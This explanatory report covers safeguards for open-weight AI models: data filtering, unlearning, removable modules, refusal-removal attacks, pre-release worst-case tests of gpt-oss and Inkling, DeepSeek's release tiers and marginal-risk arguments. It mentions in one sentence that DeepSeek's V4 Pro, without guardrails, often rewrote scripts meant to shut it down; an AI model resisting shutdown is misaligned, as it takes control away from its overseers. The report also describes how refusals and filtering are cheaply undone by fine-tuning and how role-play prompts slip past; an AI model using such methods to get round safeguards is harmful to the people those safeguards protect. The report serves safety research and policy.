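Filtering could make later refusal training harder, because the model has seen little of the subject it should refuse. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained with hidden tokens refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in other refusals. The model trained with whole documents removed refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. A developer who filters whole documents, as O'Brien and colleagues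 did, may therefore see more needless refusals after refusal training.

The advantage of filtering training data over removing knowledge after training varies between studies. By Rathi and Radford's measure, restoring the largest model's medical ability took 13 times as much text after token filtering as after a common removal method, but only 1.5 times as much after document filtering. *Deep Ignorance*, which also filtered documents, found a tenfold advantage. The two studies used different subjects, model sizes and measures, so the size of the advantage is less certain than its direction.

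Casper and colleagues cite a study that found filtering ineffective in gpt-oss, although OpenAI had tried to remove hazardous biology from the training text. Developers seldom publish how much text they removed or how they removed it, so it is hard to tell why one filter worked and another didn't. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still ranks filtering among the most durable defences, but advises developers not to rely on it alone.

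### The price of putting the knowledge back

Ten thousand steps of further training is a lot compared with what other safeguards withstand, but almost anyone could afford it. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computing. They treat the 10,000 steps as roughly enough to restore the lost performance, while O'Brien and colleagues say the models resisted that training.

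The estimate is for someone who already has suitable text and knows how to train a model, and lacking either may be an obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues used a ready-made research collection that people must apply to use. Someone without access to it would have to find and select the documents.

Maiwald and colleagues' own experiments concern protein language models, which learn from sequences of protein building blocks instead of text. Biologists use such models in research, and developers usually publish the weights. The team trained versions with 8 million to 3 billion weights, leaving viral proteins out of the training data. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins.

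Further training on the missing sequences then restored the lost performance. The most expensive case, in the largest model, cost between $47 and $79. Most of the data is public, so getting it is no obstacle. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering isn't a robust safeguard by itself, and that controlling access to the models or the most sensitive data may also be necessary.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to raise the price by training against the unwanted subject during pretraining. They filtered medical documents out of the training text, then used some of them as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary steps, the model took one step on these documents with the sign of the usual loss reversed:

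suppression loss = log p(the token that came next)

Lowering this quantity makes the correct token less likely, so the model gets worse at predicting medical text.

A model with about a billion weights, protected by filtering alone, needed training on only 0.10 million tokens of medical text to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. With suppression, it needed 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many but still only 0.01% of the text used in pretraining.

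These amounts are also far below the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, perhaps partly because Glarou and Jaggi measured how well the model predicts medical papers, and a model can learn a field's vocabulary and style before it can answer questions about the field.

Nobody can yet say with confidence how the effort needed for recovery changes in models hundreds of times larger. In the protein models, recovery took more effort as size increased. In Glarou and Jaggi's models with filtering alone, the number of tokens needed fell slightly, from 0.13 million in the smallest model to 0.10 million in the largest.

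### Putting safety examples into pretraining

A developer can also try to make refusal more durable by teaching it from the start of training. The Safety Pretraining project, whose refusal dialogues came up earlier, released versions of a small model (1.7 billion weights) that differ only in the safety ingredients in their training data. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) used these versions to test which ingredients help refusal survive. The study applied the same refusal-removing change to each version and counted refusals of 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests before and after.

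| Ingredients in the training data | Refusal of harmful requests after the change |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | Fell |
| Only text rated safe | Fell |
| Safe text, plus unsafe text rewritten as educational material | Fell sharply from a high level |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues | Fell less |
| The same rewritten text, plus labels marking harmful content | Stayed high, with a small change |
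| All of these together | Stayed high, with the smallest change |

Before modification, the version with rewritten text but no labels or dialogues refused more harmful requests than any other version, but it answered many of them afterwards. A high refusal rate in an unmodified model was therefore a poor guide to how well refusal would last.

Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that a mixture of training ingredients spreads safety cues across more of the model's internal activity, so there is no single direction to suppress. This fits the finding that more varied refusals are harder to remove by suppressing one direction, but they counted refusals and did not look for the spread inside the models. They also say in their conclusion that training on refusals alone is easy to neutralise. However, none of the versions had refusals as their only ingredient, and the one that added dialogues to rewritten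 text held up fairly well.

The results are weak evidence about determined attackers. The study tested only one kind of change, which had no effect on refusals even in Alibaba's Qwen 3, a widely used model without this special pretraining. A model that keeps refusing after that change may therefore still be vulnerable to others. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models from the same Safety Pretraining project did not consistently resist further training better than unfiltered ones.

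### Removing knowledge after training

Most developers already have a trained model and would prefer not to retrain it from scratch. Unlearning methods try to remove knowledge from such a model, usually by training it to process dangerous text badly while keeping its behaviour on other text the same. Tamper-resistant training also aims to prevent later training on harmful examples from restoring the unwanted ability. Some versions simulate an attack during training and adjust the weights to make it less effective.

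According to Casper and colleagues, developers of these methods often report that their models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. Other researchers later tested such models and found them still vulnerable. The methods that last longest also tend to damage a model's general knowledge and fluency.

The likely reason is that these methods, like other post-training, mostly leave the knowledge in place, so further training only needs to restore access to it. A model trained on filtered data has to learn the subject itself. Casper and colleagues suggest running tamper-resistant methods for longer or during pretraining, and Glarou and Jaggi's results support running them during pretraining. They also say that methods applied after pretraining may never be able to remove some kinds of knowledge deeply.

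### Confining knowledge to a removable part

A model still learns from any dangerous documents that filtering misses. Shilov and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by reserving a small part of the network for the dangerous subject. When the model trains on a document labelled as dangerous, only the reserved part changes. When it trains on a document labelled as safe, the reserved part is switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

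Unlabelled documents can change the whole network, but those on the dangerous subject tend to change mainly the reserved part, which already handles that subject. To measure this, Shilov and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted knowledge. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they removed the reserved part, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about one million tokens of it.

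They then removed knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million weights that they had trained on English Wikipedia. Restoring that knowledge took 92 million tokens of training, the same as after strict filtering, compared with 13 million after a standard unlearning method. Their method needed about 5% more computing to reach the same general ability. The model was tiny by current standards, and general biology is a much broader subject than any particular weapon.

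In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) scaled the idea up to 5 billion weights and gave each sensitive subject its own module. One training run produced a model that could run with any combination of modules. In a test with five combinations, this took a fifth as much training as five filtered models. Removing a module had nearly the same effect as never training on the subject, and was harder to reverse by retraining than unlearning was. However, the retraining used only about half a million tokens, and Roland and colleagues expect a larger effort to recover some of the ability.

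For an open release, the developer could delete the sensitive modules from the published file and keep the full model on its own servers for vetted users. The public version's weights would then lack the sensitive knowledge, unlike Fable's weights, which are the same as Mythos's. Someone who stole the full model would still get that knowledge.

The table compares the approaches on the evidence so far.

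| Approach | What is absent or suppressed | Cost | What it withstands | Harms it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Knowledge is absent | Little computing, but the loss of some harmless text | Removal of refusals and ordinary further training, but not information in the prompt or cheap, targeted retraining | Those that require specialised facts |
| Filtering plus suppression in pretraining | Knowledge is absent, and training works against learning it | Extra training steps and some damage to neighbouring subjects | About 20 times as much retraining as filtering alone in a billion-weight model | Possibly the same; tested only on medicine |
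| Safety examples in pretraining | Nothing is absent; refusal may be harder to remove | Rewriting and labelling training text | One kind of refusal removal, in a small model | Those that require little special knowledge |
| Unlearning and tamper-resistant training | Knowledge is suppressed | No new pretraining, but often some general ability | Some hostile prompts, and in one case information in the prompt, but not sustained retraining | An extra layer for models that already exist |
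| Removable parts | Knowledge is mostly absent once the part is gone | About 5% more computing in one test | About as much retraining as filtering in small tests | Specialised knowledge that vetted users still need |

### Why biology may be easier to filter than hacking

O'Brien and colleagues propose that filtering training data works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, but fails for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime. A model can pick up rudeness without any specialist text, but it can't easily work out a particular laboratory finding from everyday writing.

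The protein experiments support the first half of this. When Maiwald and colleagues left out only some groups of viruses, performance fell mainly on those groups, so the models had not worked out the missing material from related proteins. Casper and colleagues conclude more cautiously from the wider literature that filtering seems to work when it covers a whole field of science or engineering, but less well when it targets a narrow topic within one.

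Filtering a subject out of the training data also makes the model worse at related subjects. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, filtering out medical documents raised the loss on medical questions by 1.27, on biology questions by 0.44 and on general questions by 0.03. A developer can probably accept some damage to biology in a general assistant, but filtering out hacking would risk damaging programming, the most closely related subject and one of the main things people use these models for.

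Writing an exploit draws on ordinary skills, such as reading code, finding mistakes and testing a fix. A document about a security flaw is as useful to someone fixing the flaw as to an attacker, so even a perfect reader would struggle to sort such documents into safe and dangerous. Hacking also exposes filtering's main weakness more often, because the code under attack is usually in the prompt or within reach of the model's tools, and the model may need few other facts.

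This argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Casper and colleagues list offensive hacking and defensive security as an open question for filtering rather than a known failure. The closest test provides slight evidence against the argument. Roland and colleagues put cybersecurity in one module and Lisp, a programming language, in another, while other programming languages stayed in the main network. Across their four subjects, removing modules worked about as well as filtering and did little harm to the rest of the model, so at least some technical computing knowledge seems separable from general programming.

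But their cybersecurity text came from academic papers, and they measured how well the model predicted more text of that kind. A model could predict security papers badly and still find a flaw in a program. To test the claim properly, researchers would have to train two versions of a capable coding model, one with security material and one without, then compare how often each builds a working exploit and how well each does ordinary programming.

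## What should be tested before weights are released?

A developer can tighten a filter after launch but can't recall published weights, so safety tests for an open release have to happen before release. They have to cover the files people will download, without the safeguards a hosted service would add. Testers also need to try hard to bring out dangerous abilities, because some people who download the model will try too.

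A refusal rate measured on the hosted product doesn't show how the weights will behave after release, because it counts blocks by filters that stay on the company's servers and trained refusals that a downloader can remove. It also may not distinguish one model from another. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026), for an open model, compares nine models on the StrongREJECT benchmark, and all of them scored between 98.0% and 99.8%. A high score also doesn't mean that modified copies will refuse as often, as the modified copy on Prime Intellect's servers showed.

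Refusals can also hide what a model is able to do. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested gpt-oss on questions about biological threats that required long written answers. The release version scored 0 because it refused, but a copy with further training beat the expert baseline of about 20%. In cybersecurity, it would be a mistake to blame refusals for the model's failures, since gpt-oss refused none of the tasks but failed the hardest ones.

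### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI ran their study before the company released gpt-oss in August 2025. They imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software, specialist data and at least a million dollars for computing. This attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch but could train a finished one much further.

The researchers then modified gpt-oss-120b as an attacker might. They trained one copy to stop refusing, which brought refusals of unsafe requests close to 0% and left its general ability intact. They trained other copies to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. They left out AI self-improvement, the third danger OpenAI tracks, because gpt-oss was far from a worrying level and a little extra training was unlikely to change that.

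They compared the results with those of three open models and o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", its label for a model that could, for example, give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The table shows how the copy trained in biology performed.

| Biology test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | 1 point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
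| Finding errors in laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long written answers on biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four tests by SecureBio, on average | Similar | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 |

The copy trained in cybersecurity improved slightly on professional-level hacking puzzles, but the gain was within the margin of error, and o3 still did better. In simulated computer networks, every model failed every task without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and tools, which the cybersecurity training didn't fix. These results are now old, and newer open models such as GLM-5.3 are much better at hacking.

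The study also examined whether filtering training data had worked as a safeguard. OpenAI had roughly halved the data from several biology-related sources in gpt-oss's pretraining. Its closed model o4-mini, which had similar general ability, was trained without that reduction, yet the two models did about equally well on biology once both had stopped refusing. A developer that filters its training data therefore still has to test whether the filter worked.

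Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological abilities available in open models but would not significantly advance them, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. They did not give the rival open models the same extra training, so they probably overstated gpt-oss's lead. This bias strengthens the conclusion that gpt-oss added little, but the comparison doesn't show how capable someone could eventually make it.

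The AI evaluation organisation METR (2025) reviewed the methods before the release and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR's main remaining concern was how OpenAI decides that a model has reached "High". Of the four biology tests METR considered, o3 had already beaten experts on all but ProtocolQA, so the classification seemed to depend heavily on that test. However, o3 also fell short of experts on the new troubleshooting test. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not share them or the reasoning behind them.

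METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had it remove a reference to a confidential draft. METR says its conclusions did not change. METR did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights.

### How Thinking Machines assessed Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling on July 15, 2026, and explained the decision two weeks later in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). The company's own tests covered dangerous knowledge and the ability to use it, ordinary misuse, and harmful requests paired with similar harmless ones. The paired requests used text, images and audio in 17 languages.

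Four outside organisations tested Inkling before the release:

- Scale AI looked for violations of the company's rules for the model.
- Handshake AI tested how it treats vulnerable users, including in conversations about suicide and eating disorders.
- FAR.AI tried to bring out dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects.
- Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model knew it was being tested.

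The company also ran a fine-tuning study to estimate the worst case, and tested versions of the model with refusals suppressed. It concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. It chose this comparison because Inkling was not among the most capable models. It also considered whether harmful abilities could become easier to use because Inkling handles images and sound, is accessible, or is easy to customise.

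Benchmark scores don't always reflect how many people can run a model. Two models may contain the same dangerous information, but more people can run the one that works on a home computer. Even in its more compact format, Inkling needs 600 gigabytes of memory on specialised processors, far more than the smaller gpt-oss model. This makes Inkling harder to run privately, though several companies host it for customers.

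The model card gives no scores for the versions with refusals suppressed, so readers can't tell how large the remaining risk was. It reports that the released model sometimes complies with role-play and indirectly worded requests, and recommends adding filters such as Llama Guard. Such filters may do little to fix this weakness, since an earlier version of Llama Guard missed nearly all the indirect requests that got past the model in Karne's tests.

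Thinking Machines proposes moving towards open release in stages, such as monitored access through an API, fine-tuning on the company's servers and access for vetted defenders. It would widen access only when the evidence supports it, and argues that a model held back today may become safer to release as defences improve.

Each new model needs its own assessment. According to Unsloth's *Inkling*, a guide to running the models, the company released Inkling-2-Small on November 12 after training it extensively on coding. The July tests can't show whether that training also made the new model better at hacking.

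### DeepSeek's separate approval for weights

On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on serious risks. The document had disappeared from the company's website by the next day, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a Chinese news report based on copies saved by users. In the summary, DeepSeek says it remains committed to open weights because they speed up research, let outsiders examine models, let users keep control of their data and reduce dependence on any one provider.

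DeepSeek assesses weights separately from its website and API because it has less control over a model once the weights are public (刘, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, 2026). Approval for the hosted service doesn't carry over to the weights (ChinaTechNews, *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*, 2026).

Every candidate for open release has to undergo tests without guardrails in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. According to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), DeepSeek evaluates what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in that form of release reduce the risk enough. Those safeguards can include classifiers and account bans for a hosted model, but not for published weights.

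DeepSeek then places the model in one of three tiers in each area, as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes:

L1: new model < strongest open model

L2: strongest open model ≤ new model < leading closed models

L3: new model ≥ leading closed models

DeepSeek can publish an L1 model after its standard assessment. For an L2 model, it must also do a "red-line analysis", which compares the remaining risk with limits the company should not cross. It must then apply safeguards (preferably ones that still work after release), consider releasing the model in phases, and get approval from its ethics committee. It may publish the weights of an L3 model only if the analysis shows a safety margin below the red lines and the company has documented that margin internally.

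DeepSeek takes its red lines from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. These red lines depend on where people would use the model, who might misuse it and what it would enable them to do. If DeepSeek finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it can pause the release, choose another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

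### A hypothetical model in the three tiers

Suppose a company wants to publish a new model and has tested it without filters. The scores below are invented and use a scale where 100 is the most dangerous. DeepSeek relies on expert judgement and sets no fixed numerical limits.

| Area | New model | Strongest open model | Leading closed model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 64 | 60 | 78 | L2 |
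| Chemical and biological risks | 51 | 57 | 74 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 45 | 52 | 66 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 40 | 43 | 61 | L1 |

The new model is better at cyberattacks than anything people can already download, and the company has to follow the L2 procedure before publishing the weights. An overall ranking would not show this, because the new model averages 50 and the strongest open models average 53. The company might launch the hosted service with a strict cyber classifier while it carries out the red-line analysis for the weights. If the model had scored 80 on cyberattacks, it would be in L3, and the company could not publish the weights without a documented margin.

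If a rival then publishes an open model that scores 70 on cyberattacks, the first model drops from L2 to L1. Its developer no longer needs a red-line analysis, even though the weights are as dangerous as before.

### Thresholds that move when rivals release

A good argument for letting the threshold move in this way is that withholding a weaker model protects people much less once attackers can download a stronger rival. An L1 release also can't advance what the best open models can do in that area, because by definition a stronger one is already available.

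The drawback is that the least cautious developer sets the standard for everyone else. If GLM-5.3 is the strongest open model at hacking, any model slightly worse at hacking now counts as L1 in that area. The upper threshold moves too. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that open models are only months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, so an L3 model that a company held back might fall to L1 within a year without any change in its abilities.

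Releases that may each look minor can also add up to a large increase. If ten L2 releases each raise the best open score by 3 points, together they raise it by 30. Wallace and colleagues warned about this and urged developers to consider absolute risk as well as the difference from existing models. DeepSeek's policy partly addresses this by requiring risk estimates to record a release's cumulative contribution as well as its marginal one. Red lines could also stop such a series, but only at L2 and L3.

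The comparison can also miss how a model tends to behave. If the tiers compare capability, as 刘 describes them, V4 Pro would probably have been in L1, because Concordia AI found it weaker than the best open models in every area tested. But without guardrails, it often rewrote scripts meant to shut it down. DeepSeek's evaluations cover such tendencies, so the model's tier would depend on how much weight the company's experts gave them.

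### Decisions that outsiders can't check

ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek doesn't commit to publishing its full safety-margin analyses. In the model card, the company must confirm that it completed the evaluation, summarise the results and give reasons for the release. After an L3 release, outsiders might therefore learn that DeepSeek found a sufficient margin without learning how large it was.

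DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members from management and teams including safety, legal, product and operations, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). It can invite outside experts when necessary. DeepSeek requires the teams that test models to be independent of those that manage releases, but some of the people who give final approval work on the company's products. 刘 questions whether AI companies will keep such commitments when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

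Publishing fixed limits would help outsiders but would not remove the need for judgement, because tests become outdated and a limit set for one test may not make sense for its replacement. As a compromise, METR suggests that developers regularly update specific limits and share them with the public or outside reviewers before running the relevant tests.

### What later users may achieve

Tests before release can more easily show that a model is dangerous than that it will remain safe. Wallace and colleagues used fairly small training datasets and simple tools, and note that further pretraining on the missing biology might have improved gpt-oss more. METR could recommend only changes OpenAI could make within 14 business days. People who download the weights can keep working on them for years, with tools that didn't exist when the developer ran its tests.

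They can also simply try more often. If a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds 1% of the time would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level hacking puzzles. They thought this many attempts might be practical for a well-funded group searching public code for flaws, but would deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

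The tests also covered only some kinds of attacker. METR points out that OpenAI's scenario left out a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model and publishes the result. The start-up might have no harmful purpose, but its model could still give attackers a better starting point.

Testers may also fail to remove all the refusals. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* found that a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 meant to comply with everything often refused harmful requests. A capability test on such a version would give too low a score. DeepSeek's guardrail-free tests could have the same problem if the testers remove only the external filters. Checking the logs for refusals, as Concordia AI did, would reveal the problem, but the testers would still need a version that answers.

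### Whether developers test base models separately

None of the three procedures, as described, includes a separate test for base models. OpenAI modified a nearly finished, post-trained version of gpt-oss for its study. The Inkling model card describes no such test. Accounts of DeepSeek's policy refer to each candidate release and mention no special rule for base models, although the company has published a base version of V4 Pro.

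Testing a post-trained model with its refusals removed probably reveals most of the base model's knowledge, since post-training leaves most of it in place. The test could miss dangerous knowledge that the developer suppressed through unlearning after pretraining. A base model saved before the unlearning would still contain that knowledge, so a developer that publishes both versions needs to test both.

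Testers may have to change their methods for base models. A base model doesn't reliably follow instructions, so it can fail a test written as a conversation even if it could produce the answer in another format. FAR.AI says in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* that it designed its testing software for chat models and that the software may need to be adapted for base models.

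## Should capable models be released if their filters cannot go with them?

Suppose a developer's tests show that its new model, without filters, could help an amateur attack a power company's network. The developer can keep the weights on its own servers, give them only to people it has vetted, or publish them. It might also argue that the power company's own defences matter more than which it chooses. Each of these positions has serious supporters, who disagree partly about how soon someone else would publish an equally capable model.

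### How far open models trail closed ones

Open models now trail closed ones by roughly three to seven months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days open models took to match closed models' scores. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months since January on an index that combines many benchmarks. The lag is longer in hacking. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) places GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

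These comparisons can understate how far open models trail closed ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts one open model two points behind Claude Fable 5 on a general index. But the index scored Fable 5 as a product, including its fallbacks to a weaker model, so the open model may trail Fable 5's own weights by more. Some open models may also look better than they are. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) warn in *Beyond DeepSeek* that developers can game public leaderboards and that many leading models perform differently in independent tests than in their developers' own.

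If open developers keep publishing at this pace, a closed company that withholds its weights delays wide access to similar abilities by months.

### Holding back the most capable weights

*The Open-Weight Problem*, an explainer about biological risks, argues for limits on release because developers lose control over a model once it is released. People can also train a downloaded model further on virology papers, which could make it much more capable in dangerous areas. The explainer calls for serious discussion of which capable models should stay unpublished, but doesn't propose a threshold.

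The best argument for a threshold is that a company can correct the mistake of withholding a harmless model but not the mistake of publishing a dangerous one. If it withholds a model that turns out to be harmless, it can publish the weights a year later, and people lose a year of use. Waiting can therefore be worthwhile even when the company thinks the model is probably safe. But the same reasoning could justify waiting forever, since no test can rule out every later modification, so supporters of a threshold need to specify what evidence would be enough for release.

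Opponents reply that one company's restraint achieves little if others don't share it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives the example of Claude Opus 4, a closed model that Anthropic warned might pose a high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. By July 2025, DeepSeek's updated R1, which anyone could download, scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure knowledge of weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous, but the two companies did not have to meet a common standard.

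A limit in one country would have the same weakness. Meinhardt and colleagues report that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American developers did. If only American companies held back their best models, users could switch to Chinese ones.

Experts also disagree about where a threshold should be. Özcan and colleagues compare reports on AI and biological weapons from the US National Academies and the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Both institutions concluded that AI could not yet create a biological threat without substantial human expertise. The National Academies, which focused on specialised design tools, saw less urgency than RAND, which focused mainly on general language models and warned that they were quickly approaching expert level. A threshold for "biological risk" would have to specify which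 of these abilities it covers.

### Releasing in stages or to vetted users

Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, propose tiers of access rather than a choice between open and closed, with stricter conditions for more dangerous models. Most models could remain open. If a model passed a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, its developer would let only credentialed researchers download it. Medical databases such as UK Biobank already control access in a similar way. Other researchers could use a sandbox, where they could run experiments on the model without receiving its weights.

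They suggest that government AI safety institutes develop shared thresholds and tests for deciding which tier a model belongs in. A developer could also write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular release is safe enough. Each developer now judges its own models, so a model that one company considers too dangerous to publish may meet another's standard.

How well a sandbox works depends on what the user needs. A university group studying the refusal direction needs the model's activations, which a sandbox could supply. But a hospital that can't send patient records to an outside server needs the weights themselves.

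The main weakness of vetted downloads is that one leak can make the weights available to anyone, as an open release would. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of LLaMA 1 to researchers who applied, and within about two weeks someone had posted them publicly. Legal terms also offer little protection. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that people used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it. A sandbox avoids handing out copies, but someone has to pay for the computing and supervise its use.

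Staged release also has to be quick. Thinking Machines Lab, which favours moving towards openness in steps, warns that if the stages are slow, what defenders learn will be out of date. If open models trail closed ones by about three months, a developer that spends six months on vetted access may find that a rival has already published a similar model. But very short stages give defenders too little time. Z.ai's two-week delay before publishing GLM-5.3 gave selected security partners a head start, but many organisations take longer than that to install a software update.

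Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them. They think withholding them may still be the safest course, especially if governments and experts agree on it.

### Releasing widely

Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, argues that people should be able to own the AI they depend on. In his introduction to Mozilla's report, he describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. He also describes East African farmers who diagnose disease in cassava leaves with a model that runs on a phone without a signal, and a public consortium in Switzerland that trained a national model and released its weights, data and code. Krikorian writes that "none of them could have rented this".

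Meinhardt and colleagues note that open weights also help ordinary businesses, which can adapt a model while keeping control of their data. In their view, DeepSeek's R1 became popular because it was free to adapt, fairly cheap to run and good enough for many uses, even though it wasn't the best for every purpose. Thinking Machines argues that without strong open models, a few laboratories would hold most of the expertise in training and deploying AI, and everyone else would be less able to understand or govern it.

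Safety research also depends on open weights. Researchers used downloadable models to find the refusal direction, compare base models with their post-trained versions, and measure the safety gap.

But many of these benefits don't require the most dangerous models. A phone app that recognises diseased leaves would not help someone attack a power company. A limit on only the few most capable models would not affect Krikorian's examples, and researchers could still study somewhat older models. Supporters of wide release can answer that small models often learn from large ones, as R1's distilled versions did, so the limit would eventually slow progress in smaller models too. Researchers who study only older models may also miss problems that appear first in the strongest ones.

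Publishing weights also gives less transparency than supporters sometimes suggest. Thinking Machines argues that outsiders can inspect and revise its developers' choices, but Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data that the stricter definition of open-source AI requires. Outsiders can measure how such a model behaves but often can't trace that behaviour to its training data.

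The effect on security is harder to judge, and Thinking Machines considers it uncertain overall. Attackers and defenders get the same model. Defenders could use it to find and fix flaws first, or attackers could use it to exploit those flaws on the many systems that nobody has updated.

### Marginal risk

Supporters of wide release often argue that a new open model adds little danger because similar models are already available. This added danger is the marginal risk:

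marginal risk = risk if the model is published − risk if it is not

The second quantity includes everything an attacker could use instead, such as existing open models, closed models and web searches. OpenAI used this reasoning for gpt-oss, and Thinking Machines used it for Inkling. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that OpenAI's comparison is based on "a moving target", a problem that DeepSeek's tiers share.

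A hypothetical example shows how small increases in capability can add up. Suppose an attack has ten independent steps, all of which must succeed, and the best open model gives an amateur a 60% chance of completing each one. Several companies then release seven more open models, one after another, each raising that chance by 5 percentage points.

chance of completing the attack = (chance of completing one step)^10

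| Best open model | One step | All ten steps | Added by this release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the series | 60% | 0.6% | |
| Release 1 | 65% | 1.3% | 0.7 points |
| Release 2 | 70% | 2.8% | 1.5 points |
| Release 3 | 75% | 5.6% | 2.8 points |
| Release 4 | 80% | 10.7% | 5.1 points |
| Release 5 | 85% | 19.7% | 9.0 points |
| Release 6 | 90% | 34.9% | 15.2 points |
| Release 7 | 95% | 59.9% | 25.0 points |

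A benchmark that tests single steps would show the same modest gain with each release. If each company allowed itself to exceed the best open model by 5 points on that benchmark, all seven releases would pass, even though together they make the attack about 100 times as likely to succeed.

Comparing every release with a fixed starting point would show the total increase in risk. But the company behind the seventh model could fairly object that withholding it would have reduced the chance only to 34.9%, not to 0.6%. Marginal risk correctly measures the effect of that one decision, but the seven companies, or a government, can't determine from it whether the whole series of releases should happen.

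Competition makes it harder to base release decisions on marginal risk. If two companies each expect the other to publish an equally capable model next week, each can truthfully say that its own release adds almost no risk. Both then publish, and the risk is higher than if neither had. A shared limit could prevent this, but a company deciding alone can't.

If a model adds little danger because people can already download something similar, it may add little benefit for the same reason. It can still offer a better licence, a lower price or an alternative to a foreign supplier. But a developer who counts only the marginal risk of a release should also count only its marginal benefits, not the benefits of open models in general.

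### Strengthening defences outside the model

Other safeguards work regardless of which model an attacker uses. Özcan and colleagues recommend stricter screening of DNA orders and stronger cybersecurity standards for critical infrastructure, such as energy grids and nuclear plants. A company that makes DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with known dangerous ones and check who is buying it. Someone who gets detailed instructions from a model whose refusals have been removed may still need to buy the DNA. Good screening can stop that purchase, even if the buyer used a model that is already public or no AI at all.

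Software updates work in a similar way, because attackers can't use a flaw that has been fixed. The lag between closed and open models gives defenders some time to fix flaws. If a closed model can find a certain kind of flaw in January, an open model may be able to find it by July or August. By then, a browser that updates itself should be safe, but a hospital scanner that nobody can update for two years will still be vulnerable.

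This approach depends on how many people adopt the defences. An attacker needs only one DNA supplier that doesn't screen its orders. Many harms also can't be blocked at a single point. Screening DNA orders doesn't prevent scam calls or stop a chatbot from encouraging an isolated person towards violence. The costs of these defences also fall largely on others, such as the hospital that has to replace its scanner.

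Özcan and colleagues therefore want outside defences in addition to better safeguards and release standards. Thinking Machines also points out that defenders need capable models to build these protections, but wider access gives more people the chance to misuse the models.

### Publishing base models

Researchers can learn things from base models that they can't learn from a finished assistant, such as what post-training changed. A group building an assistant for a neglected language can also start from a base model and choose its own rules without first undoing another company's.

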